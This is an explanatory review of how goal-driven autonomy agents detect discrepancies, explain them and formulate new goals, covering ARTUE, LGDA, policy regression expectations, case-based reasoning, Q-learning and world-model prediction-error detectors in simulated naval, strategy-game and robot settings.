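# Learning expectations, explanations and goals in goal-driven agents

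## What a goal-driven agent has to know, and why people try to learn it

Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a design for software agents that can change their own goals while they work. An agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a simulated sea or a strategy game, and acts in it. An ordinary planning program takes a goal from a person and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it. If the sequence fails partway, the program searches for another one that reaches the same goal. A GDA agent can do the same, or it can set the goal aside and pursue a different one.

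*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the design and ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent that commanded ships in a US Navy training simulator. ARTUE depended on knowledge that people had written, including which goal suits which kind of trouble. Much of the research since has aimed at having agents learn that knowledge instead.

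### The cycle, step by step

*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) adapts an example from the ARTUE work. A naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort vessel comes across an unknown contact. The agent in charge could abort the mission and send the ships back to the port they left, or hold the convoy in place and send escorts to identify the contact. Either response puts the delivery aside, so a program that only looked for new routes to the destination would find neither.

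A GDA agent works in four steps, each of which draws on a different kind of knowledge. The first is discrepancy detection. The agent's planner, which searches for action sequences, returns a plan with an expectation for each action, which is a set of conditions that the world should meet once the agent has taken that action. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes a loop in which a controller sends the actions out for execution and compares each state it observes with the expected one. For the convoy, the expectation after an hour's sailing might be that the ships are twelve miles further on and the sea around them is empty. The contact violates the second condition, so the agent detects a discrepancy.

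Next the agent looks for an explanation, a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy. The contact might be a fishing boat, a warship or a fault in the radar. To pick one, the agent needs to know the possible causes. Many are exogenous events, changes in the world that the agent did not cause. The agent has to know under what conditions each event can happen and what it changes.

To formulate a goal, the agent then needs a rule that links situations to goals, or a record of what worked before. The explanation matters here because the same radar blip can call for different responses. The agent may need no new goal if the blip is a fishing boat, but a probable warship may justify the goal of identifying it.

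The agent now has two goals, the delivery and the identification, and has to decide what to do with both. Powell and colleagues call this step goal management, which includes adding, changing and deleting pending goals as well as picking the next one to plan for. Dannenhauer and colleagues call the fourth step goal selection, which covers only choosing among goals already available. In both cases, the agent needs some measure of how much each goal matters.

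### Where expectations come from

Of the four kinds of knowledge, expectations look the easiest to supply, since a planner already needs a description of every action. In the usual notation an action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which split into facts the action makes true (its add-list) and facts it makes false (its delete-list). If the current state s is a set of facts, the state after action a is

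s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

and the agent can run this formula forward through the whole plan.

A designer must separately choose what the agent compares with the observed world. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019) classify the options in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*. With immediate expectations, the agent checks only that the last action had its effects and that the next action's preconditions hold. If its task is to switch on a set of beacons, it will miss an opponent switching one off again after it has moved on. With state expectations, the agent detects the change because it compares the entire predicted state with the entire observed one. But it also raises false alarms, because an unpredicted patch of mud counts as a discrepancy even if it is nowhere near the agent's path.

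Informed expectations cover only the accumulated effects of the actions taken so far, so they include the beacon but not the distant mud. To compute regression expectations, the agent starts with the goal conditions and steps back through the plan. At each action, it removes the facts the action will supply and adds the facts it requires. The result is the smallest set of conditions under which the rest of the plan will still work.

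All of these depend on accurate action descriptions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a vehicle that executes a move but stays where it is. The same observation could mean that the vehicle is stuck in mud, which is a fact about the environment, or that it has broken down, in which case the description of the move action no longer fits it.

An agent may need more than an accurate description of its own actions. *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from the simulator that ARTUE later used, a program for training naval officers in anti-submarine warfare. The agent sends a helicopter to identify a ship. The planner has only the ship's current speed and bearing, so it plots an intercept that assumes neither will change. The ship then turns 180 degrees, the helicopter never comes within visual range, and the agent's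 expectation that the ship will be identified by the end of the plan proves false. The helicopter flew as its action description predicted, but the agent knew too little about the ship.

### ARTUE's hand-written rules

ARTUE detects discrepancies by set difference, listing the facts it expected but did not observe and those it observed but did not expect. To explain discrepancies, it uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system, which records which conclusions depend on which assumptions. This lets the agent suppose, for example, that there is a hidden submarine nearby and see what would follow. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of how such agents generate explanations, classes this as abductive reasoning, which means working back from an observation to an assumption that would account for it. ARTUE's planner, SHOP2, breaks large tasks into smaller ones using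 recipes that people have written.

The goals come from what ARTUE's designers called principles. Each principle describes a situation in which the agent should formulate a particular goal, and gives the goal's relative importance. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, describe the principles as a mapping from explanations to new goals, with a hard-coded "intensity" level that the goal manager uses for ranking. In one of the test scenarios, Iceberg, the agent starts out carrying cargo between two points. Then lightning strikes an iceberg, a severe storm comes up and another ship begins to sink. Principles for this scenario might look like the following, where both the wording and the numbers are illustrative:

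```
IF    a severe storm is approaching
THEN  formulate the goal "own ship is in shelter"      intensity 5

IF    a vessel nearby is sinking
THEN  formulate the goal "its crew is rescued"         intensity 8
```

If the cargo run has intensity 2, an agent with these two rules will go to the sinking ship, then make for shelter, and then return to its cargo. The designer decided in advance that rescue outranks shelter. Even if the storm is bad enough to sink the rescuer too, the rescue goal keeps its intensity of 8 unless the designer anticipated that case and wrote another rule for it.

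The agent did well with its rules. Molineaux and colleagues report good performance in the simulator, and they found that each component contributed to it. Designers still work this way, too. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, print the goal-formulation rules for a simulated boat that looks for tsunami survivors around a group of islands. The boat runs through a fixed list of conditions and acts on the first that holds:

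- if it has as many survivors aboard as it can carry, it takes them to base;
- if it knows where a survivor is, it goes to the nearest one;
- if it reached base with fewer people than it had picked up, because waves had swept some overboard, it returns to the area it surveyed last;
- otherwise it surveys the coasts.

The designer also writes the expectations by hand, as name-value pairs inside each action's definition. Such a list is attractive because anyone who reads it can say what the boat will do next.

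### What an expert cannot write down

Writing rules by hand fails when the author does not know what to put in them. An expert may not know what every action will do in every state, particularly when other ships or players are moving at the same time. The expert also cannot list every discrepancy that might occur, and the right goal may be unclear even for those listed. Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), in the workshop proceedings *Goal Reasoning*, treat this as normal in complex environments, where people cannot feasibly encode which goals to pursue in every conceivable state.

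Powell and colleagues needed 40 to 70 logical statements to describe one situation in the naval simulator, meaning the state, the discrepancy and its explanation. Forty independent yes-or-no facts already allow about a trillion combinations. Rules make this manageable because each one ignores most of the facts. The researchers estimate that one to five statements are typically enough to identify when a goal applies. But somebody has to know which statements those are, and the rules cover only the kinds of situation their author had in mind. ARTUE had no proper response to a new situation if nobody had written a principle for it.

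The opening paper in Aha and colleagues' volume, by Robert Bobrow and three co-authors, shows a failure of this sort. A simulated car can follow a route and keep its lane, but it doesn't know that ice is a hazard. It begins a turn on an icy patch and loses traction. Its ordinary control loop tries to correct the course by turning the wheel further, and the car hits the building on the far corner. In a second version, the car monitors its own predictions. When they fail, it suspends the route and gives priority to regaining control and avoiding a crash. It slides past the junction, stops, plans a new route and records ice as a road hazard, so it steers around the next patch. The recovery depends on safety goals the designers built in, but the car learns that ice is a hazard from its own experience.

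Rizzo and colleagues say goal reasoning is especially relevant where it is impossible or infeasible to specify the goal for every contingency in advance. Yet a designer writes the conditions under which their boat formulates each goal. These conditions are four general rules that cover a very large number of states, so the designer no longer has to match goals to states, but must still foresee every type of trouble.

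McKenney and Ruml propose solving the problem by removing the goal rules. Their agent has costs instead of goals: 80 for losing a cargo ship, 40 for losing its own Navy ship, and 1 for moving a square. Each turn, it samples possible worlds that fit what it has seen, simulates each available action in all of them, plans a few steps ahead, and picks the action with the lowest average cost. On 200 random seven-by-seven grids with hidden submarines, it did better than fixed patrols and a patrol that reacted to attacks, and worse only than a planner that could see every submarine. It also patrolled, although nobody had given it a goal to do so.

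The critics also have a fair point about the earlier evidence. ARTUE got worse when its designers removed the goal-reasoning component, but an agent designed differently might not need one. However, the critics did not run ARTUE on their grids, which are far simpler than the naval simulator. Their approach also relies on hand-written knowledge, since people chose the costs and wrote the model of submarine behaviour that the agent plans with. So there is still a case for learning, although the agent would have to learn a cost function and a predictive model instead of a set of rules.

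### Learning from stored cases

Two methods recur in attempts to learn GDA knowledge, often in the same system. One is case-based reasoning, in which the agent keeps a case base, a collection of past situations, each stored with its response or outcome. The agent handles a new situation by finding a similar one in the case base.

The process has four stages, which textbooks call retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose the convoy agent has a stored case in which an unidentified contact was fast, closing on the convoy and silent on the radio, and the agent responded by sending an escort to identify it. Now a new unidentified contact appears, also fast and closing, but it answers the radio. To retrieve a case, the agent scores every stored case for similarity and takes the one with the highest score. The simplest score is the share of facts that match, here three out of four, or 0.75. To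 reuse the case, the agent adopts the same goal and substitutes the names of the current ships. Suppose the contact turns out to be a coastguard vessel and the convoy has lost an hour unnecessarily. The agent, or someone supervising it, then revises the response so that the convoy carries on when a contact answers the radio. Finally, the agent retains the corrected case, which will match the next contact that answers better than the original case does.

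This works without anyone writing a general rule, and a single experience is enough to change what the agent does. The weak point is the similarity score. A description contains 40 to 70 facts, but only a handful matter, so a plain count of matches can mostly reflect coincidences, such as two helicopters that happened to be in the same place. Designers therefore give each fact a weight, which a person or a program has to set.

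An agent can use a case base without learning what goes in it. Powell and colleagues describe an earlier agent, which Muñoz-Avila and others presented in 2010, that had two case bases, both filled in by hand. One held the next state to expect, given the current state and goal, and the other held the goal to adopt for a given discrepancy. The format is still useful for learning, because an agent can add a record far more easily than it can rewrite a rule.

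### Learning from reward

The other method is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It suits problems where no one can say what the right choice is, but the agent receives a score, or reward, that reflects how things are going. The difficulty is that benefits can be delayed, so the agent has to credit them to earlier choices. If the convoy stops to investigate a contact, for example, the drawback is immediate, while any benefit comes later, when no ship sinks.

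It does so by keeping a number for each pair of situation and choice, the Q-value, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect in the long run if it makes that choice there and chooses well afterwards. After every choice it corrects the number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in and a is the choice it made, which in a GDA agent is sometimes an action and sometimes a goal. The reward that followed is r, and the resulting situation is s′. The highest Q-value among the choices a′ available in s′ is max Q(s′,a′), the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old one.

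The term in brackets is the error, which is what the choice now appears to be worth minus what the agent had thought it was worth. Say the convoy agent values "investigate" at 2 when it meets a contact. It investigates, receives a reward of r = −1 because of the delay, and arrives in a situation whose best choice it values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the choice now looks worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The error is 6, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2.6. If similar contacts keep turning out the same way, the estimate will gradually approach 8. High values spread backwards through the table in this way, one situation at a time.

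An agent that always took the choice with the highest Q-value might never find out that another was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy selection, in which the agent takes that choice with probability 1 − ε and picks at random from all the choices with probability ε. With four possible goals and ε = 0.1, it takes the goal with the highest Q-value 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time. Designers often reduce ε as training goes on.

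In a problem with finitely many situations and choices, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every choice in every situation and lowers α at a suitable rate. This can take a very large number of trials in practice. Basic Q-learning also stores a separate value for each pair of situation and choice, so the agent can't apply what it learns about one contact to a slightly different one. Case-based reasoning helps here because the agent can attach Q-values to cases and look up the nearest case. The system's builder also has to define the reward, which is usually much less work than writing rules for every kind of discrepancy, but a mistake in the reward affects every goal the agent learns to prefer.

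### Which systems learn which pieces

Six systems account for much of the early work, and they differ in which pieces they learn. *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, by Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, presents LGDA, which combines case-based reasoning with reinforcement learning. Its successor, GRL, also learns from reward. EISBot, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, learns from recordings of expert play, as described in *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy*. T-ARTUE replaces ARTUE's hand-written principles with a teacher. FoolMeTwice and GATAR learn the causes of surprises. In the table, a tick marks a piece that the system learns. If there is no tick, people supply the piece or the system does without it.

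| System | Expectations | Explanations | Goals | Source |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| LGDA | ✓ | | ✓ | Reward |
| GRL | ✓ | | ✓ | Reward |
| EISBot | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Expert demonstrations |
| T-ARTUE | | | ✓ | Teacher |
| FoolMeTwice | | ✓ | | Own experience |
| GATAR | | ✓ | | Own experience |

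## Learning what should happen after each action

LGDA starts out knowing what each action could lead to, but has to learn by playing how likely each result is. In *Case-Based Learning in Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents for Real-Time Strategy Combat Tasks*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha use it to command small armies in Wargus, a modified version of Warcraft II. For example, the agent's action model, which people provided, lists three possible results when an archer attacks a footman within range: the footman dies, the archer dies, or both do.

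### The expectation case base

The agent keeps what it finds out in an expectation case base. For every state s and action a that it has tried, this holds a list of next states with a probability for each. When the agent takes a in s, it waits a fixed time and observes the new state s′. It then raises the probability of s′ and lowers the probabilities of the other states on the list. If s′ isn't on the list yet, the agent adds it with a low probability. The simplest way to do this is to count:

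p(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that ended in s′.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the archer has attacked ten times from the same state, killing the footman seven times and dying three times. The case base stores these outcomes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In the eleventh attack the footman dies, so the probabilities become 8/11 and 3/11, or about 0.73 and 0.27. In the twelfth both die, so the case base adds that outcome with probability 1/12, or about 0.08, and the older two fall to about 0.67 and 0.25.

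LGDA takes the most probable next state on this list as its expectation and compares it with the observed state, number by number. A state in Wargus is a count of the units of each type in each army. In an example from Jaidee and colleagues with two unit types, the agent has two units of each type and the enemy has one of the first and two of the second, so the state is (2, 2, 1, 2). The agent expects the enemy to lose its only unit of the first type, which would give (2, 2, 0, 2). Instead, the agent loses one of its own units and observes (1, 2, 1, 2). The first and third numbers differ from the expectation, and this pattern of matches and mismatches is the discrepancy LGDA uses to look up its next goal. The pattern doesn't include the size of the difference, so losing one footman and losing ten produce the same discrepancy.

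This is a coarse description of a battle that leaves out the units' positions and how badly hurt they are. Jaidee and colleagues say it works surprisingly well as long as neither side can create new units, the map has no obstacles and the agent can see the enemy's forces. The state also has to be coarse because the agent learns about each state separately. On the smaller of their two maps, each army starts with four footmen and one unit of each of four other types, which allows 5 × 2⁴ = 80 possible armies a side and 6,400 states. On the larger map, each army starts with sixteen footmen and four units of each other type, which allows about 113 million states. LGDA trained there for 20 rounds, so it can't have visited more than a tiny fraction of them.

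### When normal outcomes count as surprises

The most-probable-state rule discards most of the information in the case base. If an action leads to one state 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the rule raises a false discrepancy in 30% of normal executions, even when the agent has learned those probabilities exactly. A plan with ten such actions produces three false discrepancies on average and has only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of producing none. Further training won't help, since the estimates are already right. False discrepancies also matter more in LGDA than in a program that only logs errors, because the agent reconsiders its goal after each one.

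Flagging only outcomes whose learned probability is below 5% is an improvement, but it fails when an action has many rare normal outcomes. With this rule, the agent raises no false discrepancies in the 70/30 case and still reacts to something it has never seen. But if one outcome happens 60% of the time and ten others happen 4% of the time each, the rule flags all ten, even though they are normal.

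The agent can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one, and raising a discrepancy only if the total is below 5%. For any of the ten rare outcomes, the total is 40%, so the agent carries on. The table shows how often each rule flags a normal outcome in these two invented cases.

| Rule for raising a discrepancy | Outcomes at 70% and 30% | One outcome at 60%, ten at 4% |
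|---|:---:|:---:|
| Anything except the most probable state | 30% | 40% |
| Any outcome with probability below 5% | 0% | 40% |
| Any outcome in the least likely 5% | 0% | 0% |

If the probabilities are right, the last rule keeps the rate of false discrepancies below 5% per action for any distribution. But at a rate just under 5%, about 40% of ten-action plans would contain at least one false discrepancy.

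Tolerant rules also miss some faults. If a fault makes the 30% outcome happen every time, each occurrence looks normal on its own and neither 5% rule ever fires. To catch this, the agent has to look at runs of outcomes. Three 30% outcomes in a row have a probability of 2.7%, and six in a row less than 0.1%. This requires a second threshold, for how long a run must be before the agent flags it.

All of this assumes the agent has seen enough trials to estimate probabilities reliably. If an outcome hasn't occurred in ten trials, its true probability could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. It takes 59 trials without the outcome to conclude that it happens less than 5% of the time. In a case base covering thousands of states, few entries will have that many trials, and early on most of the discrepancies the agent detects will reflect its inexperience. A sensible design would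 record the number of trials with each probability and wait to flag discrepancies until that number is large enough. The agent would then be slow to notice trouble in rarely visited states, which may be where trouble is most likely.

### Faults that come to look normal

A case base that keeps learning has the opposite problem later on. Suppose the convoy agent has taken the action "sail for an hour" 100 times from the same state, and each time the ships ended up twelve miles further on. Then a rudder starts to stick, and they make only nine miles. With counting, the first nine-mile hour has a frequency of 1/101, or 1%, and the agent flags it under the 5% rule. The fifth has a frequency of 5/105, or 4.8%, and the agent flags that too. At the sixth the figure is 6/106, or 5.7%, and the alarm stops, although nobody has touched the rudder. (This is for an agent that updates the case base before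 it checks. If it checks first, the seventh occurrence is the first to pass.)

A longer record of normal behaviour only delays this. If a fault begins after N normal outcomes and then happens every time, it reaches the 5% threshold after N/19 occurrences, so after 1,000 normal hours the agent would flag only the first 52 faulty hours. The most-probable-state rule flags the fault for longer, until the nine-mile hours outnumber the twelve-mile ones. After that, it raises a discrepancy when the ships sail properly.

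If the convoy really does make nine miles an hour now, the planner should use nine, or every arrival time it computes will be too early. So the learning is not simply mistaken. The problem is that the planner and the monitor use the same numbers, although the planner needs a prediction of what will happen and the monitor needs a standard for what ought to happen.

Between test games, Jaidee and colleagues erased whatever the LGDA agent had learned during testing, so their experiments could not have shown the effect building up over a long deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) does show it, in monitors for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold, and it keeps adjusting the threshold after deployment. When it adjusted after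 every episode, failures entered its record of what is normal, so it caught only 29.4% of failing episodes, with false alarms in 0.5% of successful ones. When it adjusted only after successes, it caught 94.1% of failing episodes, with false alarms in 8.2% of successful ones.

One response is to freeze the expectations when training ends. The agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) learns a set of rules that predict the next state, then stops learning and watches for transitions that break them. One trigger for an alarm is a prediction that fails on more than two visits in a row to the same state. The researchers tried several thresholds and chose two to balance false alarms against missed changes, giving more weight to not missing changes. The agent resumes updating its rules only after an alarm, so it can't learn to expect a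 fault without first raising one. The drawback is that the agent can't learn anything training left out until it causes an alarm, and a harmless permanent change will trigger an alarm just as a broken part would.

The agent can also forget old evidence. Instead of counting outcomes, it moves its estimates by a fixed fraction each time, say 1%. It multiplies every probability on the list by 0.99 and adds 0.01 to that of the outcome it just observed. The agent then adapts to a lasting change at the same speed however long its history is, but it also comes to treat a lasting fault as normal at that speed. With a 1% rate, the sticking rudder reaches 5.9% on its sixth occurrence, whether it follows 100 normal hours or 10,000. A counting agent with 10,000 normal hours would have flagged the fault more than 500 times. Estimates for rare but normal outcomes also shrink when those outcomes don't occur.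 One that starts at 10% and doesn't occur for 100 trials drops to 3.7%, so the agent flags it when it returns.

Keeping two models deals with the conflict more directly. The planner uses a working model that changes after every action, while the monitor uses a reference model that changes only when something approves the change. After six bad hours, the working model assigns the nine-mile result a probability of 5.7%, while the reference model still assigns it zero. The agent can therefore plan for slower ships and keep reporting the rudder problem. Adjusting a threshold only after successes is a version of this approach in which success determines what may enter the reference model.

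An agent that updates its expectations only after successes needs a reliable signal that the task succeeded, and it can still learn from faults too mild to cause failure, such as a convoy arriving three hours late. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports that even with updates restricted to successes, its monitor gave false alarms on 19% to 37% of successful episodes under "compound drift", when failures came close together. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe metacognitive expectations, which could serve as another check on updates. These are expectations about the agent's own reasoning, for example that it will produce an explanation after finding a discrepancy. If a car brakes much harder than the agent's action model predicts and the agent finds no explanation, the missing explanation triggers a diagnosis of the model. People still have to write these expectations by hand.

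### What to expect from a policy

The expectations described so far each apply to one action, but an agent also needs to know whether its whole course of action is still on track. This is harder with a policy than with a plan, because a plan has one predicted series of states, while a policy specifies an action for each possible result of the previous one and so allows many series. LGDA follows a policy for every goal, and reinforcement learning also produces policies.

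Comparing whole states causes false alarms when an agent follows a plan. In *Policy Regression for Monitoring Execution in Goal Reasoning Systems*, Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila point out that it can also leave an agent stuck when it follows a policy. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which an agent stacks blocks into towers, a spare block might appear on the table. The block doesn't obstruct anything, but no state in the policy contains it, so the agent has no action to take. An agent using immediate expectations would ignore the spare block, but it would also miss the collapse of a tower it had already built.

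They keep only the conditions that the rest of the policy will probably need, and give each one a probability. This extends regression expectations from a single plan to a tree of possible futures. The computation still works backwards from the goals, but at each action it considers every possible outcome, multiplies the probabilities of the resulting conditions by that outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each condition. It assigns probability 1 to the goals at the end states and to each action's own preconditions. It also carries back the probability of reaching a dead end, where the goal can no longer be reached. Policies often contain loops, such as picking up a dropped block and trying again, so the procedure follows each branch only once along any path.

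The same researchers work through an example in *Computing Policy's Regression Expectations in Probabilistic Domains* (2020). An agent is about to put block 1 on block 2 to finish a tower, in a world where an arsonist sets blocks alight at random. The action works 90% of the time. It knocks block 2 off the tower 8% of the time, and 2% of the time block 1 falls to the floor, where the agent can't get it back. Going backwards from the finished tower gives these conditions:

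- nothing is on top of block 1 or block 2, with probability 1;
- block 1 is not on fire, with probability 1;
- block 2 is not on fire, with probability 0.08, since the agent has to pick it up again only if it falls.

The chance of a dead end is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.038 = 0.023, where 0.038 is the chance of a dead end once block 2 has fallen off.

The agent raises a discrepancy when what it observes brings its chance of success below 0.5. If block 2 catches fire at this point, the chance is still 1 − (0.08 + 0.023), or about 0.90, so the agent carries on. That is sensible if the only goal is to build a tower, but wrong if the tower mustn't be burning. The calculation can't account for that requirement because this version starts from an empty set of goals.

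The agent also uses these reduced sets of conditions to choose its actions, so an extra block no longer leaves it with nothing to do. After each action, it looks in the policy for a successor state whose conditions hold and does what the policy prescribes there. If several states fit, it chooses the one with the best chance of success.

### How the policy expectations performed

Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila compared four kinds of expectation in the same agent: immediate, informed, regression without the goals, and regression with them. In the arsonist's world, the agent had to build a tower of ten blocks, and it adopted the goal of putting out any fire it noticed. A run failed if the finished tower was too short or any block in it was burning. They also penalized each run for the time the tower's blocks had been on fire.

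The agent failed nearly every time when it used immediate expectations or regression without goals. It made its ten stacking moves and stopped, whether or not there was a tower. With informed expectations it had the highest costs, because it let blocks burn until it needed them. Its costs were much lower when it used regression with goals, because it knew which blocks would end up in the tower and could put them out immediately. It failed 17% of the time with this method.

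That 17% is about as low as the figure could be. The policy reached the goal with probability 0.83, and nine stacking moves, each with a 2% chance of an unrecoverable drop, are enough to give a failure rate of about 17%. The 2020 paper reports 13% for what appears to be the same experiment, but 17% fits the stated probabilities better.

A second test put the agent on a ten-by-ten grid with three beacons to switch on and limited fuel. Squares next to the agent could turn to mud, and lit beacons could go out again. Informed expectations again used the most resources, this time because the agent kept driving into the mud. Regression with goals used slightly more than immediate expectations or regression without goals, but the agent failed very often with the latter two because it never noticed when a beacon behind it went dark.

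Knowing the goals made most of the difference, which is a problem for learned policies because reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward, and often nobody has specified which facts should be true at the end. An earlier paper by the pair, *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, gives a partial solution. Its method assumes that the goals are among the effects the policy produces, so it collects all the effects and works backwards from them. In a version of the arsonist's world where a failed move knocked over the whole tower but never led to a dead end, the agent failed 0% of the time. The drawback is that an agent that can't tell the policy's side effects from its goals will protect both.

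A larger gap is that a planner produced every policy in these experiments, using action descriptions and outcome probabilities that people supplied. The method should also work with a learned policy if the agent can learn the descriptions and probabilities too, and an expectation case base is one way to get the probabilities. But errors in the probabilities can put an estimate on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. If a condition matters in 40% of futures and the agent estimates that figure from ten trials, there is a 17% chance that the estimate exceeds 50%, in which case the agent raises a discrepancy it shouldn't. With 100 trials, the chance is under 2%. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila name learning the probabilities during execution as future work, and say that an agent doing so would have to reason about its confidence in its own expectations.

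### Novelty as prediction error

Case bases and regression both work on facts that are either true or false. Fuel levels, speeds and joint angles almost never match a prediction exactly, so agents that predict them need some tolerance. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a hand-written solution in which the agent predicts an interval. If the fuel level lies between l and u and a journey of distance d should burn f(d), the agent expects a level between l − f(d) and u − f(d) afterwards and raises a discrepancy only if the level is outside those bounds.

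A learned world model can work without the formula. It is usually a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the size of its prediction error serves as the discrepancy. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) shows that this error can reveal both a single failed actuator and a change in gravity. It also warns that an error does not necessarily mean danger or misbehaviour. This is the same problem as with the spare block, because a world model predicts everything the agent senses, whether or not it matters to the task.

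The robots in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) track two errors in their world model's predictions, one for observations and one for reward. The researchers found that both errors stay mostly flat once the model has finished training, so a fixed threshold was enough to detect abnormal situations. The reward error roughly measures relevance, since a change that leaves the reward as predicted may not matter much. Their approach also assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model is, because both learned from the same data.

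*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested how well prediction error reveals a slow change. Hong trained agents to control four simulated walking robots, then trained a world model for each on the agent's own movements. Each test episode ran for 1,000 steps. The first 300 were clean, and after that Hong corrupted the robot's velocity readings, usually by an amount that grew steadily at a rate of ε per step. Hong tested 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of settings. Three types of detector monitored the world model's prediction error: one compared its running average with the clean part of the episode, one tracked its variance, and one checked whether it exceeded nearly all of the clean errors.

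All of the detectors found almost nothing below a certain drift rate and almost everything slightly above it. The table gives the range in which this threshold fell for different settings of the running-average detector.

| Robot | Error before drift | Drift rate where detection begins | Telling drift from ordinary noise |
|---|:---:|:---:|---|
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | Good for most detectors |
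| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | Good for most detectors |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | No better than chance at a drift rate of 0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | More detections bring more false alarms |

On Walker2d, the detectors went off in 12% to 44% of episodes with practically no drift. A goal-driven agent that relied on them would reconsider its goals unnecessarily in those episodes. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over about half the time even without drift, the detectors could respond too late to be useful. At a drift rate of 0.05, the robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had responded.

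When Hong made the world models' networks larger, their error on HalfCheetah fell from 0.254 to 0.145, but the drift rate needed for detection hardly changed. The running-average detector measures errors against their normal spread, which shrinks along with the errors. Slow drift went undetected here because it was smaller than the ordinary noise. The reason was different for the sticking rudder, since these world models had stopped learning before the test. If they had kept training on the corrupted readings, they could have learned the drift as well.

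No detector caught a disturbance that swung back and forth, at any strength up to 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle. That explanation is doubtful, because the detectors use the squared error at each step, and squared errors don't cancel. Swinging and steady drifts are also hard to compare. A steady drift of 0.01 per step has shifted the readings by 7 at the end of an episode, while a swinging one of strength 0.01 never shifts them by more than 0.01. But the size of the shift can't fully explain why the detectors missed the swinging drifts, since some detectors on Ant caught steady drifts that never reached a shift of 0.5.

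Even a good error signal needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The detector pedm was the best at scoring disturbed moments higher than the same moments in clean runs. It still took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm, in episodes of 334 steps, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. When the disturbance was a delay in the agent's observations, pedm took 322.8 steps. Another detector, tsf, took only 72.6, but it ranked disturbed moments above clean ones just 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its alarms are weak grounds for changing a goal.

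## Learning to explain surprises

After an agent detects a discrepancy, it has to work out the cause, which it often can't observe. It can learn a model of when hidden events happen and what they change, or it can store explanations of past discrepancies and pick the one that best fits the new discrepancy.

Suppose the convoy's ships lose half their speed in a narrow strait. An agent that learns event models might work out, after a few such slowdowns, that kelp slows ships in shallow water. Its planner could then route the next convoy around the shallows. An agent with stored explanations might recall a ship slowed by a net around its propeller, and send a diver. The event model lets the agent predict and avoid the trouble, but usually takes several examples to learn. An agent can respond from a single stored explanation if the new case resembles the old one.

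The idea of storing explanations comes from how people explain things. In *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, Schank and Leake (1989) observed that people often remember an old explanation and adapt it. In *Abduction, Experience, and Goals*, Leake (1995) compared this with programs that reason backwards from an observation through chains of causes. Those programs ignore both earlier explanations of similar situations and the purpose of the new explanation. A goal-driven agent uses an explanation to choose a goal, so it needs only enough detail to tell which goal is right.

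### Recognizing an unknown event

*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) extends ARTUE into FoolMeTwice, an agent that learns models of exogenous events. Its explanations are histories, which list in order the agent's observations, its actions and the events it inferred. An event model has preconditions and effects, like an action model, but an event happens as soon as its preconditions hold.

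A search program called DiscoverHistory looks for a history without contradictions. A contradiction occurs when one item in the history makes a fact false, a later item needs it to be true, and nothing in between changes it. The program can resolve a contradiction by adding an event, removing one, or changing an assumption about something the agent couldn't see at the start.

Sometimes DiscoverHistory can't resolve a contradiction using the events the agent knows. Molineaux and Aha take an example from the novel *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup enters a swamp with a kind of quicksand. The agent knows that she was at her house and later under a tree, and then finds that she is sinking, which no event it knows could cause. DiscoverHistory can then add a made-up event whose only effect is that Buttercup starts sinking. This event doesn't explain why she sinks, but it records which fact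 changed and between which two moments.

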